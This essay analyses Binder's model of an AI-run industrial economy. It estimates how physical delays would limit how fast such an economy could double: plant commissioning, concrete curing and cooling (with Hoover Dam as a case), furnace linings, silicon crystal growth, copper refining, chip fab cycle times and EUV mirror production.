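Binder's early calculations used one lag for all structures and another for all equipment. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own lags. One covers building a structure or fabricating a machine. A second covers commissioning in the industry that receives it, so a building for a smelter takes longer to become useful than a similar building for a furniture maker. Further lags cover producing materials and parts, transporting them, and any curing at the plant.

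Some of the present-day figures from which Binder starts are:

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Building a ship's hull | 12 months |
| Assembling an aircraft | 9 to 12 months |
| Fabricating a power transformer | 3 months |
| Producing most manufactured goods | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Producing aluminium or cement | 1 week |
| Producing iron and steel | 3 days |
| Refining oil or making petrochemicals | hours to a day |

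Binder counts fabrication time but not time in the queue, so a transformer counts as three months even if the buyer waits three years. For an economy run by advanced AI, he removes all regulatory and administrative time and speeds up physical work to the fastest pace anyone has demonstrated, assuming robot crews that work around the clock and make heavy use of prefabrication. This cuts most production cycles to a third of their length, and commissioning to roughly a third. Some processes limit how far he cuts: concrete hardening, furnace linings curing, catalyst conditioning, the slow rise in the share of good chips from a new plant, and biological growth.

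With these lags and today's production methods, the economy grows at 0.68 a year and doubles in about twelve months. The simpler version, with six months for structures and about five weeks for equipment, gives 0.63, so the extra detail changes little at this speed. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from buildings. Binder also estimates that the economy could double in four to eight months if producers chose methods suited to cheap robot labour. The same lags slow growth more in that case. He notes that he relied heavily on AI assistance for the appendices, which contain the lag data, and that they are less polished than the main text.

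Leaving out the queue is right for an economy in which the number of transformer plants grows along with everything else. It would be wrong for the first few years, when there are too few plants, but Binder models that transition separately. The calculation also leaves out permits because it is meant to cover only physical limits.

Using the fastest demonstrated times is more debatable. A plant needs all its parts, so one late delivery can delay the whole plant even if the others arrive in record time, and a record for a car factory is weak evidence of how fast a refinery could be built. But Binder's starting figures are not extreme. He allows twelve months for a ship's hull, almost nine times the wartime average for a complete Liberty ship, although modern ships are much larger and more complicated.

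The threefold cut in commissioning time is the most doubtful. Binder assigns commissioning lags to nineteen industries, most of them in metals, mining, refining, chemicals, cement, chips, aircraft and electric power. A threefold cut is easy to believe where crews' working hours limit the pace, because working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 gives more than four times as many hours. But crews often commission heavy plants around the clock already, so the saving there would have to come from something other than longer hours.

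In an aluminium smelter, the speedup could come from working in parallel. A smelter makes metal in hundreds of separate electrolytic cells. Suppose it has 300 and its crew can start two a day. Starting them all then takes 150 days, even if each cell needs only a few days to heat up and a few weeks to settle. With more crews and equipment, the operators could start many more cells at a time, and the time needed would fall to that of one cell. A threefold speedup may even be too cautious an estimate for a plant like this.

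Refineries are harder because their units process one another's output, so operators usually start them in order. Operators could test several units at once with feedstock bought from elsewhere. Restarting a refinery after planned maintenance repeats much of the heating and conditioning of a first start-up, but typically takes days or weeks. A first start-up takes longer largely because the crew is still finding leaks, wiring faults and design mistakes. The hundredth copy of a plant should have fewer of these than the first, but some faults can be found only by running the plant. Each repair may then require cooling the plant down and heating it up again.

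At a steam power station, crews have to clean the pipes, bring the turbine up to speed in stages and connect the generator to the grid. The buyer may then want a trial run of, say, thirty days without a fault, which more robots would not shorten. But the station produces electricity during the trial, so the trial delays the final payment more than it delays growth. Solar farms face even less delay, because builders can connect one block of panels while installing the next.

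The foundries that Saville describes remain the worst case. If their two to three years of high rejection rates were cut to a third, eight to twelve months would remain. The resulting delay depends on how many good castings the foundry makes in the meantime, since a plant that rejects half its output still delivers the other half.

Cutting commissioning time by a factor of three matters more as growth speeds up. Suppose a plant produces nothing until commissioning ends, and the cut shortens commissioning from nine months to three. If the economy doubles every year, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in nine months and 1.2 in three. If it doubles every three months, the factors are 8 and 2, a difference that could decide whether such growth is feasible. If it doubles every three weeks, they are about 8,000 and 20, and 20 is still a very heavy penalty. Reducing it to 2 would require commissioning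 every such plant in three weeks.

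## Materials that must cure, cool or crystallise

Some heavy plants take a long time to start because concrete has to harden and new furnace linings have to dry. Adding more robots doesn't speed up either process. If physics does set a minimum doubling time for an automated economy, materials like these are a plausible cause.

### Why these steps are slow

Many of these steps depend on a chemical reaction. Molecules react only when they collide with enough energy, and heating raises the share that have it. Chemists describe the effect with the Arrhenius equation:

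rate = A × exp(−E / RT)

Here T is the absolute temperature, R is the gas constant, and A and E depend on the reaction. For ordinary cement, E is about 40 kilojoules per mole, so the reaction runs about eleven times as fast at 70 °C as at 20 °C. Heating can therefore speed up a slow reaction if it doesn't damage the product.

The other cause of delay is that heat and moisture take time to move through a solid. To travel a distance L, heat needs roughly

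t ≈ L² / α

where α is the thermal diffusivity, a measure of how quickly temperature differences even out in a material. Doubling the distance quadruples the time, because twice as much heat has to leave and it flows at half the rate. For steel, α is about 12 square millimetres per second, so heat crosses 100 mm in about 10,000 / 12 = 830 seconds. The same sum gives the other entries:

| Distance to the surface | Steel (α ≈ 12 mm²/s) | Concrete (α ≈ 1 mm²/s) |
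|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 14 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1 m | 23 hours | 11.6 days |

In a slab that cools from both faces, L is half the thickness, so these are the times for slabs 20 cm and 2 m thick. After these times, about a tenth of the original temperature difference remains in the middle. The times assume that something, such as running water, keeps the surfaces cold. A thick piece of steel in still air cools much more slowly, because air removes heat poorly.

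The formula agrees well with engineering practice. The American Concrete Institute's *Report on Thermal and Volume Change Effects on Cracking of Mass Concrete* (2007) gives the time that concrete walls need to reach a stable temperature: an hour and a half for a wall 6 inches thick, a week for 5 feet, two years for 50 feet and about 200 years for 500 feet. Each tenfold increase in thickness multiplies the time by roughly a hundred. With L as half the thickness, the formula gives 1.6 hours, 6.7 days, 1.8 years and 184 years.

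Moisture moves through hardened concrete thousands of times more slowly than heat does, so a thick wall can take years to dry. Builders don't have to wait for that, because concrete doesn't harden by drying.

### Concrete

Concrete hardens because minerals in the cement react with water to form a gel that binds the sand and stones together. This reaction, called hydration, starts quickly but slows once the gel coats the cement grains, because water then has to pass through the coating. Finer cement hardens faster because the reaction has less distance to travel into each grain.

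*Why do we test concrete compressive strength after 28 days?*, an article on the engineering website The Constructor, gives the strength of concrete as 16% after one day, 40% after three, 65% after seven, 90% after fourteen and 99% after 28. These figures are rough, and the type of cement and the weather can change them a lot.

Concrete is usually tested for strength at 28 days, but builders can start building on it sooner. According to the American Concrete Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the specified strength is based on 28-day tests unless the construction documents state otherwise, while tests at three or seven days monitor early progress. A new foundation doesn't carry its full load at once, since the frame comes first and the machines much later. A builder could also order concrete twice as strong as the design requires. According to The Constructor's figures, it would reach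 the required strength in about five days, but it would need more cement.

Factories that make concrete beams and panels heat the concrete so that it cures faster. It typically reaches its 28-day strength in 16 hours or less, and each mould is reused every day, according to a Canadian industry bulletin, CPCI's *Curing of High Performance Precast Concrete*. That is 42 times faster, and heating to 70 °C would account for a factor of eleven at most, so much of the gain presumably comes from mixes that harden quickly or end up stronger than they need to be. At least one growth model treats two weeks as the physical minimum for curing precast concrete, which looks far too long.

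Factories can't cure concrete at much higher temperatures because above about 70 °C, ettringite, a mineral that normally forms while concrete is fresh, may form after it has hardened and crack it. Steam curing can also leave more large pores and a lower final strength, according to *Optimization of steam curing regime for high strength self consolidating concrete* (2012), which cites a stricter Canadian and German limit of 60 °C for concrete in damp places. Heating has to be gradual too. South Australia's rules require concrete to be more than two hours old before steaming and limit heating and cooling to 24 °C an hour (DPTI, *Low Pressure Steam Curing of Precast Units*, 2018). At that rate, going from 20 °C to 70 °C and back takes about four hours. With the two-hour wait, that leaves about ten hours of a 16-hour cycle at full heat.

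Builders can shorten the wait by using calcium sulfoaluminate (CSA) cement, which hardens through a faster reaction. Concrete made with it typically reaches 4,000 pounds per square inch in three hours, according to CP Tech Center's *Calcium Sulfoaluminate Cements* (2024), a brief sponsored by the US Federal Highway Administration. Ordinary building concrete often has 28 days to reach that strength. Road crews use CSA cement to replace sections of highway and runway overnight. CSA concrete shrinks about a fifth as much as ordinary concrete when it dries, but it gains strength more slowly in cold weather. Salt also sometimes penetrates it more easily, and then the mix needs an additive that blocks its pores.

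CSA cement costs several times as much as ordinary cement. If CSA cement cost $600 a tonne and ordinary cement $150, using CSA would add about $190 to the cost of a cubic metre of a typical concrete mix, which contains about 420 kg of cement. That would be a large increase in the cost of a pavement, but a very small one for a factory full of expensive machinery.

Thick concrete made with fast cement may crack as it cools. Hydration gives off heat, and a mix that hardens in three hours gives off much of it in that time, so the middle of a thick block gets much hotter than the outside. In a large enough structure, cooling takes far longer than hardening.

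### Hoover Dam

Hoover Dam contains 3.25 million cubic yards of concrete. According to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Concrete*, the bureau's engineers calculated that if the dam were built in a single continuous pour, it would take 125 years to cool to the temperature of its surroundings, and the stresses would make it crack and crumble. That estimate is roughly consistent with the American Concrete Institute's figure of 200 years for a thickness of 500 feet. The diffusion formula gives 125 years for a thickness of about 410 feet, which is between the dam's 660 feet at the base and 45 feet at the top.

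The cooling time mattered because concrete shrinks as it cools. If the builders had sealed the joints while the dam was still warm, further shrinkage could have opened new cracks. Boulder City Magazine describes the 125 years as the wait before builders could safely finish filling the joints with grout, a mixture of cement and water. Engineers had in mind the St. Francis Dam near Los Angeles, which had failed in 1928. J. David Rogers, in *Hoover Dam*, describes the large shrinkage cracks that had run across it.

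The builders solved the problem by shortening the distance the heat had to travel. They built the dam as columns of separate blocks, from about 60 feet square at the upstream face to 25 feet square at the downstream face, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Frequently Asked Questions and Answers*. They could add no more than five feet of concrete to a block in 72 hours. Dividing the dam this way would not have been enough by itself, because heat at the bottom of a five-foot layer needs about four weeks to reach the top, and by then the crew could have buried that layer under several more.

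Crews therefore laid loops of one-inch steel pipe in each layer. They first pumped river water through the pipes, then chilled water from a refrigeration plant that could make 1,000 tons of ice a day. The Bureau of Reclamation gives the total length of pipe as more than 582 miles, and Boulder City Magazine gives 662. If the horizontal spacing between loops was about the same as the depth of a layer, the heat had to travel only two or three feet, which takes about a week by the formula. Cooling would have taken longer in practice, because a thin pipe draws off less heat than a whole cold surface.

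The Bureau's engineers learned about cooling from several increasingly large dams, including Owyhee Dam in Oregon. But Hoover was the first major use of cooling pipes, according to the American Concrete Institute's *Cooling and Insulating Systems for Mass Concrete* (2005). *Cooling mass concrete* (2013) covers the history of both dams.

The first concrete went into the dam on 6 June 1933, and cooling ended in March 1935, 21 months later. Crews had left an eight-foot slot in the middle of the dam to reach the cooling pipes, and Rogers notes that they filled it only after the water stopped circulating. As the blocks cooled, workers filled the pipes with grout and forced more grout into the joints between the columns, joining them into one solid mass. They poured the last concrete on 29 May 1935.

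The builders of Hoover Dam cut the concrete's cooling time from 125 years to less than two, and nearly all of the cooling happened while they were still pouring. They finished the project in five years, two fewer than the contract allowed. To cool the concrete this quickly, they had to pay for a refrigeration plant and leave hundreds of miles of pipe inside the dam.

At five feet every 72 hours, a dam 726 feet high still takes at least 14 months to pour, however many people work on it. Later builders mixed in crushed ice, sometimes cooling the fresh concrete to 40 °F. Builders now usually start the cooling water immediately, whereas Hoover's builders waited several weeks or more. An economy that doubled every three months would still grow about 130-fold in 21 months, so building such a dam would make little sense when thinner structures could supply its power.

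The same method can help wherever designers can change an object's shape or put cooling inside it. Factory foundations are rarely more than a few metres thick, and builders can divide them or run cooling pipes through them. But manufacturers cannot run pipes through a growing crystal, and shortening the path for heat does not speed up a reaction that is inherently slow.

### Furnace linings

Smelters, cement works and glass plants line their furnaces and kilns with refractories, ceramics that withstand extreme heat. Many linings are castables, a kind of concrete that workers pour in place. A new castable lining contains water, some of it bound in its minerals. If operators heat the lining too fast, the water turns to steam before it can escape. Steam in a closed pore reaches about 40 atmospheres at 250 °C, enough to break pieces off a weak lining, sometimes violently.

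Operators therefore raise the temperature gradually, often by 15 to 30 °C an hour, and pause to let the water escape. A common rule of thumb is that each pause should last an hour per inch of lining thickness. A 12-inch lining heated to 1,000 °C at 20 °C an hour, with three such pauses, would take about 85 hours, or three and a half days.

Silica brick takes longer to heat because it expands abruptly at certain temperatures as its crystals change form, and uneven expansion cracks it. Glass furnaces often need one or two weeks to heat up. Coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for blast furnaces and contain a lot of silica brick, can need about ten weeks. An AI model's estimates for plants designed to start as soon as possible allow one to two weeks for heating refractory linings. Estimates from an AI model are weak evidence, but these are in line with ordinary practice.

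Manufacturers can speed up the drying of a furnace lining by mixing in plastic fibres, which melt at about 160 °C and leave channels for the steam. They can also dry and fire large pieces of lining in a factory, so that only the joints need drying on site, but these pieces cost more and the joints wear out sooner. Linings of ceramic fibre need almost no drying and can heat up within hours, but molten metal and slag destroy them, so they suit furnaces that only heat solid parts.

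These shortcuts help more with the water than with the expansion. A thick brick lining still has to warm evenly, and by the diffusion rule a lining twice as thick takes four times as long. Steelmakers can avoid the ten weeks of heating by using electric furnaces and iron made with gas or hydrogen, which requires no coke, though those furnaces also need refractory linings.

### Silicon crystals

Computer chips and most solar cells start as a single crystal of silicon. In the usual method, the Czochralski process, a machine dips a small seed crystal into molten silicon at about 1,414 °C and slowly pulls it upwards while turning it. More silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its crystal pattern. Freezing releases heat, which has to escape through the crystal above, and this limits the speed:

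v = k × G / (ρ × H)

Here v is the pull rate, k the thermal conductivity of the hot crystal, G how steeply the temperature falls along it, ρ its density and H the heat each kilogram releases as it freezes. With typical values (k = 22 watts per metre per degree, G = 3,000 degrees per metre, ρ = 2,300 kg per cubic metre and H = 1.8 million joules per kg), the limit is about 1 mm a minute. Real machines run at about that speed. At that speed, a two-metre crystal, or ingot, takes 33 hours to pull. Melting the silicon, starting and finishing the crystal, and letting it cool bring the total to about three days.

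Faster pulling tends to leave clusters of missing atoms, which can spoil chips. Another method, float-zone growth, melts only a narrow band of a silicon rod at a time. It can grow crystals at several millimetres a minute, but it is more expensive and usually produces narrower crystals. Manufacturers have pulled thin ribbons of silicon for solar cells at centimetres a minute, which is possible because a thin sheet loses heat easily. The ribbons had more defects and made less efficient cells.

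The slow growth of silicon crystals does not limit how much silicon the world can produce, because manufacturers can run more machines. If a machine grows a two-metre ingot every three days, and each ingot yields 2,000 wafers (the thin discs on which manufacturers make chips), then one machine supplies about 670 wafers a day and 150 machines supply 100,000. Each ingot would still take three days to grow, but turning a finished wafer into chips takes much longer.

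Silicon carbide, which manufacturers use in efficient power electronics, often grows by less than a millimetre an hour. Adding furnaces raises output here too, but each furnace produces so little that it takes a long time to recoup the investment in it. One design for a fast-growing solar power system therefore uses ordinary silicon switches, although this requires a magnetic core about 2.7 times as heavy.

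### Copper and nickel

Copper from a smelter is about 99% pure, which isn't pure enough for most wiring. Refiners purify it by electrorefining. They hang slabs of the copper in an acid bath and pass a current through, which dissolves copper from the slabs and deposits it on thin plates opposite, leaving most of the impurities behind. Nickel refiners use much the same process, and a batch of either metal takes about a week.

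The current determines how fast the layer grows. At 300 amperes per square metre, copper builds up at about 0.95 mm a day, so a week adds nearly 7 mm to each side of a plate. A higher current speeds this up, but the liquid next to the plate then runs short of copper, and the metal grows in branching spikes that trap impurities or cause short circuits. Faster refining also uses more electricity. Refining now takes roughly 250 kilowatt-hours a tonne, so even doubling that would add only tens of dollars to the cost of a tonne of copper, which is worth thousands.

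Refiners could finish a batch sooner at the same current by making the plates thinner. Refineries have long grown thin starter sheets in about a day, then peeled them off. Harvesting all the copper that way would require about seven times as much handling, which robots could do cheaply. The slabs that supply the copper often take around three weeks to dissolve, so refiners would have to cast them thinner too. Copper foil manufacturers deposit metal more than ten times as fast by pumping the solution past a rotating drum, though they usually start with copper that is already pure.

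### How much the economy would grow during each wait

The table shows how many times larger an economy would become during each wait. The effective cost of anything tied up for the whole wait rises by the same factor.

| Step | Time | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months | Doubling every two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concrete, full strength | 28 days | 1.05 | 1.24 | 4 |
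| Ordinary concrete, two-thirds strength | 7 days | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
| Heat-cured concrete parts | 16 hours | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| CSA concrete | 3 hours | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Coke ovens | 10 weeks | 1.14 | 1.7 | 32 |
| Slow-heating furnace lining | 2 weeks | 1.03 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Castable furnace lining | 3.5 days | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.2 |
| Silicon ingot | 3 days | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| Copper or nickel, thick plates | 7 days | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.4 |
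| Copper, thin sheets | 1 day | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

None of these waits would matter much to an economy that doubled every year. If it doubled every three months, coke ovens would be a serious burden, and waiting 28 days for every foundation would be enough of a problem to make faster concrete attractive. If it doubled every two weeks, neither would be practical, but the economy could use CSA cement and make steel without coke.

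Silicon and copper would cost somewhat more at that speed, but they make up a small part of most machines. Refined copper and nickel account for about 4% of the energy needed to build the solar power system mentioned above. If that energy rose to 1.4 times its current amount, the total would rise by less than 2%, even if refiners kept growing thick plates.

Furnace linings are a more serious constraint at a two-week doubling time, because an entire smelter may stand idle while its lining heats up. If that took two weeks, it would double the smelter's effective cost. If such plants made up a tenth of all capital, this would be like raising the cost of all capital by 10%, which would slow growth a little. Operators could avoid part of that cost by heating one furnace while others in the same plant were running.

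## Making computer chips

Robots, factory controls and data centres all need computer chips, and people who doubt that an automated economy could double in a year often give chips as the reason. A chip plant, or fab, takes in blank wafers cut from silicon ingots. A wafer of advanced chips spends about 90 days in the fab before it can be cut up. People often confuse this time with three others: the years it takes to build a fab, the months it takes to raise its yield (the share of its chips that work), and the time it takes to make its lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto the wafers.

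Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares several ways AI could help produce better AI, and chip production has the longest delays. Training a new model takes about three months. Bringing a new chip technology into the fabs and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new fabs takes years. Forethought still thinks it about 80% likely that automated chip production could by itself keep AI progress accelerating, because twice as many robots could build twice as many robots and fabs. On this view, the delays would slow each doubling but not prevent it.

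### A wafer's passage through the fab

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above them. To make a typical layer, machines clean the wafer, deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine light through a patterned plate called a mask. They then etch away the unprotected parts of the film, strip off the coating and inspect the result. Some layers also need time in a furnace, or a beam of ions that changes the silicon's electrical properties.

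A chip's layers have to be built in a fixed order because each one rests on the one below and must line up with it to within a few nanometres. The transistors also need furnace steps hot enough to ruin copper wiring, so the wiring has to come later. Extra machines could process more wafers at once, but each wafer would still need its layers added in sequence.

Chipmakers name each generation of chips by a length in nanometres, and newer generations have smaller numbers. According to *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, a 2017 Semiconductor Engineering article, a 28 nm chip needs 40 to 50 mask layers and a 14 or 10 nm chip needs about 60. The industry expected 7 nm chips to need 80 to 85. Fabs took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average, and the best took 0.8 days. At those rates, a 7 nm wafer would take nine to eighteen weeks.

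The industry's own figures are similar. An engineer's review on the website EmbeddedRelated quotes the Semiconductor Industry Association, which said in 2021 that processing a wafer takes 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips, with up to 1,400 steps. Cutting up the wafer, packaging the chips and testing them can take six more weeks, for a total of up to 26. A new design also needs a set of masks before the first wafer can start. A survey cited by Semiconductor Engineering found that a mask took one to two weeks to make. However, a mask shop can make several at once, and the fab can reuse the set for every later wafer.

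### Processing and queueing

Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting for a machine. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) measured the wait in two simulated fabs, each with more than a thousand machines and at least 500 steps per product. One fab made two products in large volumes and the other made ten in smaller volumes. The wafers travelled in batches called lots, which usually hold 25. The table shows how many days each lot took on average under the industry's usual scheduling rules and under a scheduler the researchers trained.

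| Type of lot | Processing alone | Usual rules | Trained scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, two-product fab | 17.3 | 71–73 | 52 |
| Ordinary, ten-product fab | 17.3 | 52 | 44 |
| Priority, two-product fab | 19.7 | 27 | 27 |
| Priority, ten-product fab | 17.3 | 24 | 24 |
| Top priority, either fab | 24.8 | 34 | 34 |

Under the usual scheduling rules, processing accounts for a quarter to a third of an ordinary lot's time and almost three-quarters of a priority lot's. Better scheduling helped ordinary lots a good deal but priority lots hardly at all, because priority lots had little waiting left to remove.

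A fab can't give every lot priority, because moving one lot ahead makes another wait longer. Shinde, in *Modeling and Simulation of a Semiconductor Manufacturing Fab for Cycle Time Analysis*, simulated an Intel fab making two processors and found that priority scheduling shortened the average time for one and lengthened it for the other. DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that Chinese companies were willing to pay TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, 40% more for priority production, known as "super hot runs".

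Spare machines would shorten the wait for everyone. Fab owners avoid buying them because the machines are expensive, and for the same reason they send each wafer back to the same machines for layer after layer. When Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication*, trained software to run a simulated fab, they rewarded it for throughput and for keeping the machines busy, which are the usual aims of a fab manager. But busy machines cause queues. In the simplest model of a queue, in which lots arrive at random and the time each needs also varies at random,

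total time = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machines are busy. An ordinary lot in the two-product fab needs 17.3 days of processing and takes 71 days in all, which corresponds to u = 0.76. If the owner bought twice as many machines and made the same number of wafers, u would fall to 0.38 and the total time to about 28 days. A real fab is a network of many queues, so this is only a rough guide, but an ASML executive told Semiconductor Engineering much the same: a fab with very little work runs at close to its processing time.

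Buying a second set of machines to save 43 days is worthwhile only if the economy grows fast enough. An economy that doubles every year grows by less than 9% in 43 days, and one that doubles every three months grows by 39%, so neither would gain enough to justify twice the equipment. An economy that doubles every three weeks grows about fourfold. The true saving would be about 2.5 times smaller, because the fab adds value to a wafer gradually, but it would still exceed the cost of the equipment. A very fast economy would therefore run about half as many wafers through each machine as fabs do today, and most of the queue would disappear.

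Even the processing time includes some waiting. Robert Leachman, an industrial engineer at Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a wafer might need only a minute in the lithography machine, but its lot can spend 45 minutes there because every wafer has to wait for the others to finish. Smaller lots would save some of this time but require more handling.

Advanced chips need 1,000 to 1,400 processing steps, more than the simulated ones. If 500 steps take 17.3 days, then that many steps of similar length would take five to seven weeks. Binder starts from 90 days for an advanced wafer and assumes that an economy run by AI could cut this to a third, or 30 days. That looks slightly optimistic, because priority lots in the simulation finished only two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. Reaching 30 days would probably take smaller lots or faster machines as well as empty queues.

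Chipmakers can also shorten the customer's wait by keeping unfinished chips in stock. EmbeddedRelated quotes Pericom Semiconductor, which stored partly processed wafers that it could turn into any of several products in as little as five weeks. Finished wafers that only needed cutting and packaging took three weeks or less. This also works in an automated economy, as long as the chip designs stay the same.

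### Raising the yield

A new fab produces many chips that don't work. A speck of dust or a slight misalignment can ruin a chip, and larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of good chips is

yield = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. With D = 0.5, a small chip of 1 square centimetre has a yield of 61%, while a large AI processor of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 2%. Reducing D to 0.1 raises the yields to 90% and 45%. Designers can rescue some large chips by including spare circuits and switching off the faulty ones.

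Engineers find the causes of defects by changing a setting and checking the result, and the time a wafer takes to go through production slows them down. The Semiconductor Industry Association says it takes about 24 weeks to perfect a process and raise yields and volumes. That is less than twice the 90 days a wafer spends in production, so engineers can't be waiting for finished chips after each change. They learn much of what they need from measurements taken partway through and from lots started a few days apart. Cutting production time to 30 days would shorten this work too.

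A fab that copies an existing one can skip part of the search for good settings. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC improves the yield at one fab and then transfers the settings to others. TSMC says this transfer was 20% faster for its 2 nm chips than for its 3 nm chips, but it doesn't disclose how long the transfer takes. It also says that a central control system that coordinates its largest fabs has made yield improve faster. But IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) warns that targets for yield and ramp-up speed are becoming harder to meet, because fabs have to combine more kinds of equipment and software.

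An automated economy that built the same fab hundreds of times would have less to learn from each new one, though every site would still have some faults of its own. A fab also sells its good chips while the yield is rising. A 24-week ramp-up would therefore be tolerable if the economy doubled every year, since it would grow by only 38% in that time. If the economy doubled every three weeks, it would grow 256-fold over the same 24 weeks, and most of the fab's output would arrive too late to contribute much.

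### Adding fabs

Saville estimates that a fab costs $15–20 billion and takes three to four years to build and bring to full output. Much of that is ordinary construction work, which robot crews could speed up, as with other factories. A chipmaker can also build several fabs at once. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* reports that TSMC built or converted nine fab phases (sections of a site that open separately) a year in 2025 and 2026, up from four or five before. It also reports that TSMC's capacity for 2 nm chips and their successor should grow by 70% a year through 2028, doubling about every 16 months.

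With human workers and ordinary finance, growth would thus come close to the one-year doubling time that Forethought and Binder consider for the whole economy. But the growth starts from a small base. Borecraft estimates 2 nm capacity at about 90,000 wafers a month by the end of the first year, though other estimates reach 140,000. The lower figure is about 1.1 million wafers a year, or 8% of the 13 million that TSMC gives for its six largest sites. Some of the new capacity also comes from converting older lines, and an economy that had to double all its fabs couldn't do that.

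### Mirrors for lithography machines

The most advanced fabs use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. Its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, short enough to print very fine patterns in one exposure. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and focus it with mirrors instead of lenses. The Dutch company ASML makes all commercial EUV machines, and the German company Zeiss makes their mirrors.

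To make a mirror, Zeiss grinds and polishes a block of special glass, measures its surface, calculates where it is too high and removes a little more glass there, using a beam of ions in the last stages. It repeats these steps until the remaining errors are smaller than an atom. It then coats the mirror with dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, which reflect about 70% of the light, and aligns it with the other mirrors in a frame. ASML adds a light source and the moving tables that hold the mask and the wafer, and tests the machine. Workers then take it apart, ship it in dozens of containers and rebuild it in the customer's fab, where installation and adjustment can take several months. The whole process, from the first polishing to the first commercial wafer, probably takes a year or more.

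Saville says that the polishing "physically cannot go faster" and that each mirror takes weeks. This is at least plausible for one mirror. The whole mirror must be at an even temperature to be measured to within a fraction of an atom's width. By the diffusion formula, a temperature difference in a glass mirror 20 cm thick takes about four hours to shrink to a tenth of its original size, and a measurement this precise may require a much longer wait. If each round of measuring and polishing took a day, twenty rounds would take almost three weeks. Software that better predicted how much glass the beam would remove could reduce the number of rounds, so the time isn't strictly fixed even for one mirror.

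But Saville also concludes that doubling the output of EUV machines would take five to seven years, even with a mobilisation like the Manhattan Project. Slow polishing doesn't imply such a long delay. He gives ASML's present output as 48 machines a year. Each has about ten mirrors, so Zeiss has to finish about 480 mirrors a year. If each took eight weeks, about 74 would be in progress at any time, by Little's law, and doubling the output would raise that to 148. Zeiss would need more polishing machines, measuring instruments and clean rooms, but it wouldn't have to finish any mirror faster. Saville suggests building several polishing plants, but he doesn't say what would then take five to seven years. If the time is mostly for training people, full automation would remove the delay. If it is for building the measuring instruments, which have to be even more accurate than the mirrors, some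 of the delay would remain.

ASML itself was less pessimistic. In November 2022 it told investors that it was preparing to make 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026, along with 20 of a more advanced type by 2027 or 2028. It had sold about 40 the year before, so it expected to more than double its capacity in about four years. Zeiss had to expand too, and ASML had already agreed in 2016 to contribute about €760 million over six years to Zeiss's research, equipment and suppliers. Sales have stayed well below the plan. Weak orders seem to explain this better than a shortage of mirrors, because sales fell from 53 EUV machines in 2023 to 44 in 2024, and Zeiss is very unlikely to have become slower at polishing in a single year. The standard machine also handles more wafers than it used to, about 220 an hour in 2024 compared with about 125 in 2017.

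Doubling the number of machines in use, however, would take more than doubling yearly output. ASML has delivered roughly 300 EUV machines so far, and at 48 a year it would take more than six years to deliver another 300. For the number in use to double every year, ASML and Zeiss would first have to increase their output about sixfold and then keep doubling it annually. The sixfold increase would take about two and a half years if output doubled annually from the start, or 13 to 18 years if each doubling took five to seven years, as Saville estimates.

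### Can a larger chip industry make up for long waits?

In 2026, a reader commented on the first part of Binder's series that doubling the production of leading-edge chips every year with current technology might be difficult, and could be the main obstacle to doubling physical capital. The reader thought this was unlikely to prevent fast growth, all things considered, but wanted someone to analyse it. As mentioned earlier, Binder replied that chips are a small share of capital, even on pessimistic assumptions about cost, and that a larger chip industry could offset the long lead times. The reader countered that more spending might not be enough to expand such a complex industry so enormously, and that the shortage might appear at the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder remained sceptical but acknowledged that he hadn't investigated chips in detail, and that his model of the transition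 might not show a chip shortage because it groups chips into a larger industry category.

Binder's figures imply that replacing 160 million American workers would take roughly $260 billion worth of chips, or about 0.7% of the country's productive capital. He assumes that a server costing $425,000, including its part of the data centre, can do the work of about 130 people, and that chips make up about half the cost. The estimate leaves out the chips inside machines, but it supports his claim that the share is small.

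But the amount of computing needed to replace a person is very uncertain. Binder relies on an estimate by Joe Carlsmith whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000, so the true figure could be a hundred times higher. The table shows the doubling time at which chips would absorb half of all investment, calculated with the earlier formula for a slow part in a fast economy. The 26-week wait is the industry's current maximum for making and packaging a chip, and the eight-week wait assumes that producers remove most of the queueing.

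| Computing needed per worker | Chips' share of capital | With a 26-week wait | With an 8-week wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's central estimate | 0.7% | 26 days | 8 days |
| Ten times as much | 7% | 7 weeks | 15 days |
| A hundred times as much | 30% | 21 weeks | 6 weeks |

At a doubling time of one year, Binder's answer holds in every row. At three months, it holds in the first two rows, but in the third only if the wait is shorter. At three weeks, it holds only if producers shorten the wait and AI needs no more than about ten times as much computing as Binder assumes. Binder grants that computing a thousand times as expensive could greatly slow growth, but he expects the cost of running AI to keep falling.

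EUV machines take longer to make than chips, but they are an even smaller share of capital. At about $220 million each, 48 machines a year cost about $11 billion, which is less than 0.05% of what the world invests in buildings and equipment. With a one-year wait, EUV machines would take up half of all investment only if the economy doubled about once a month. An economy with many more data centres would need to spend a larger share of its investment on EUV machines, so it would reach that point at a slower growth rate.

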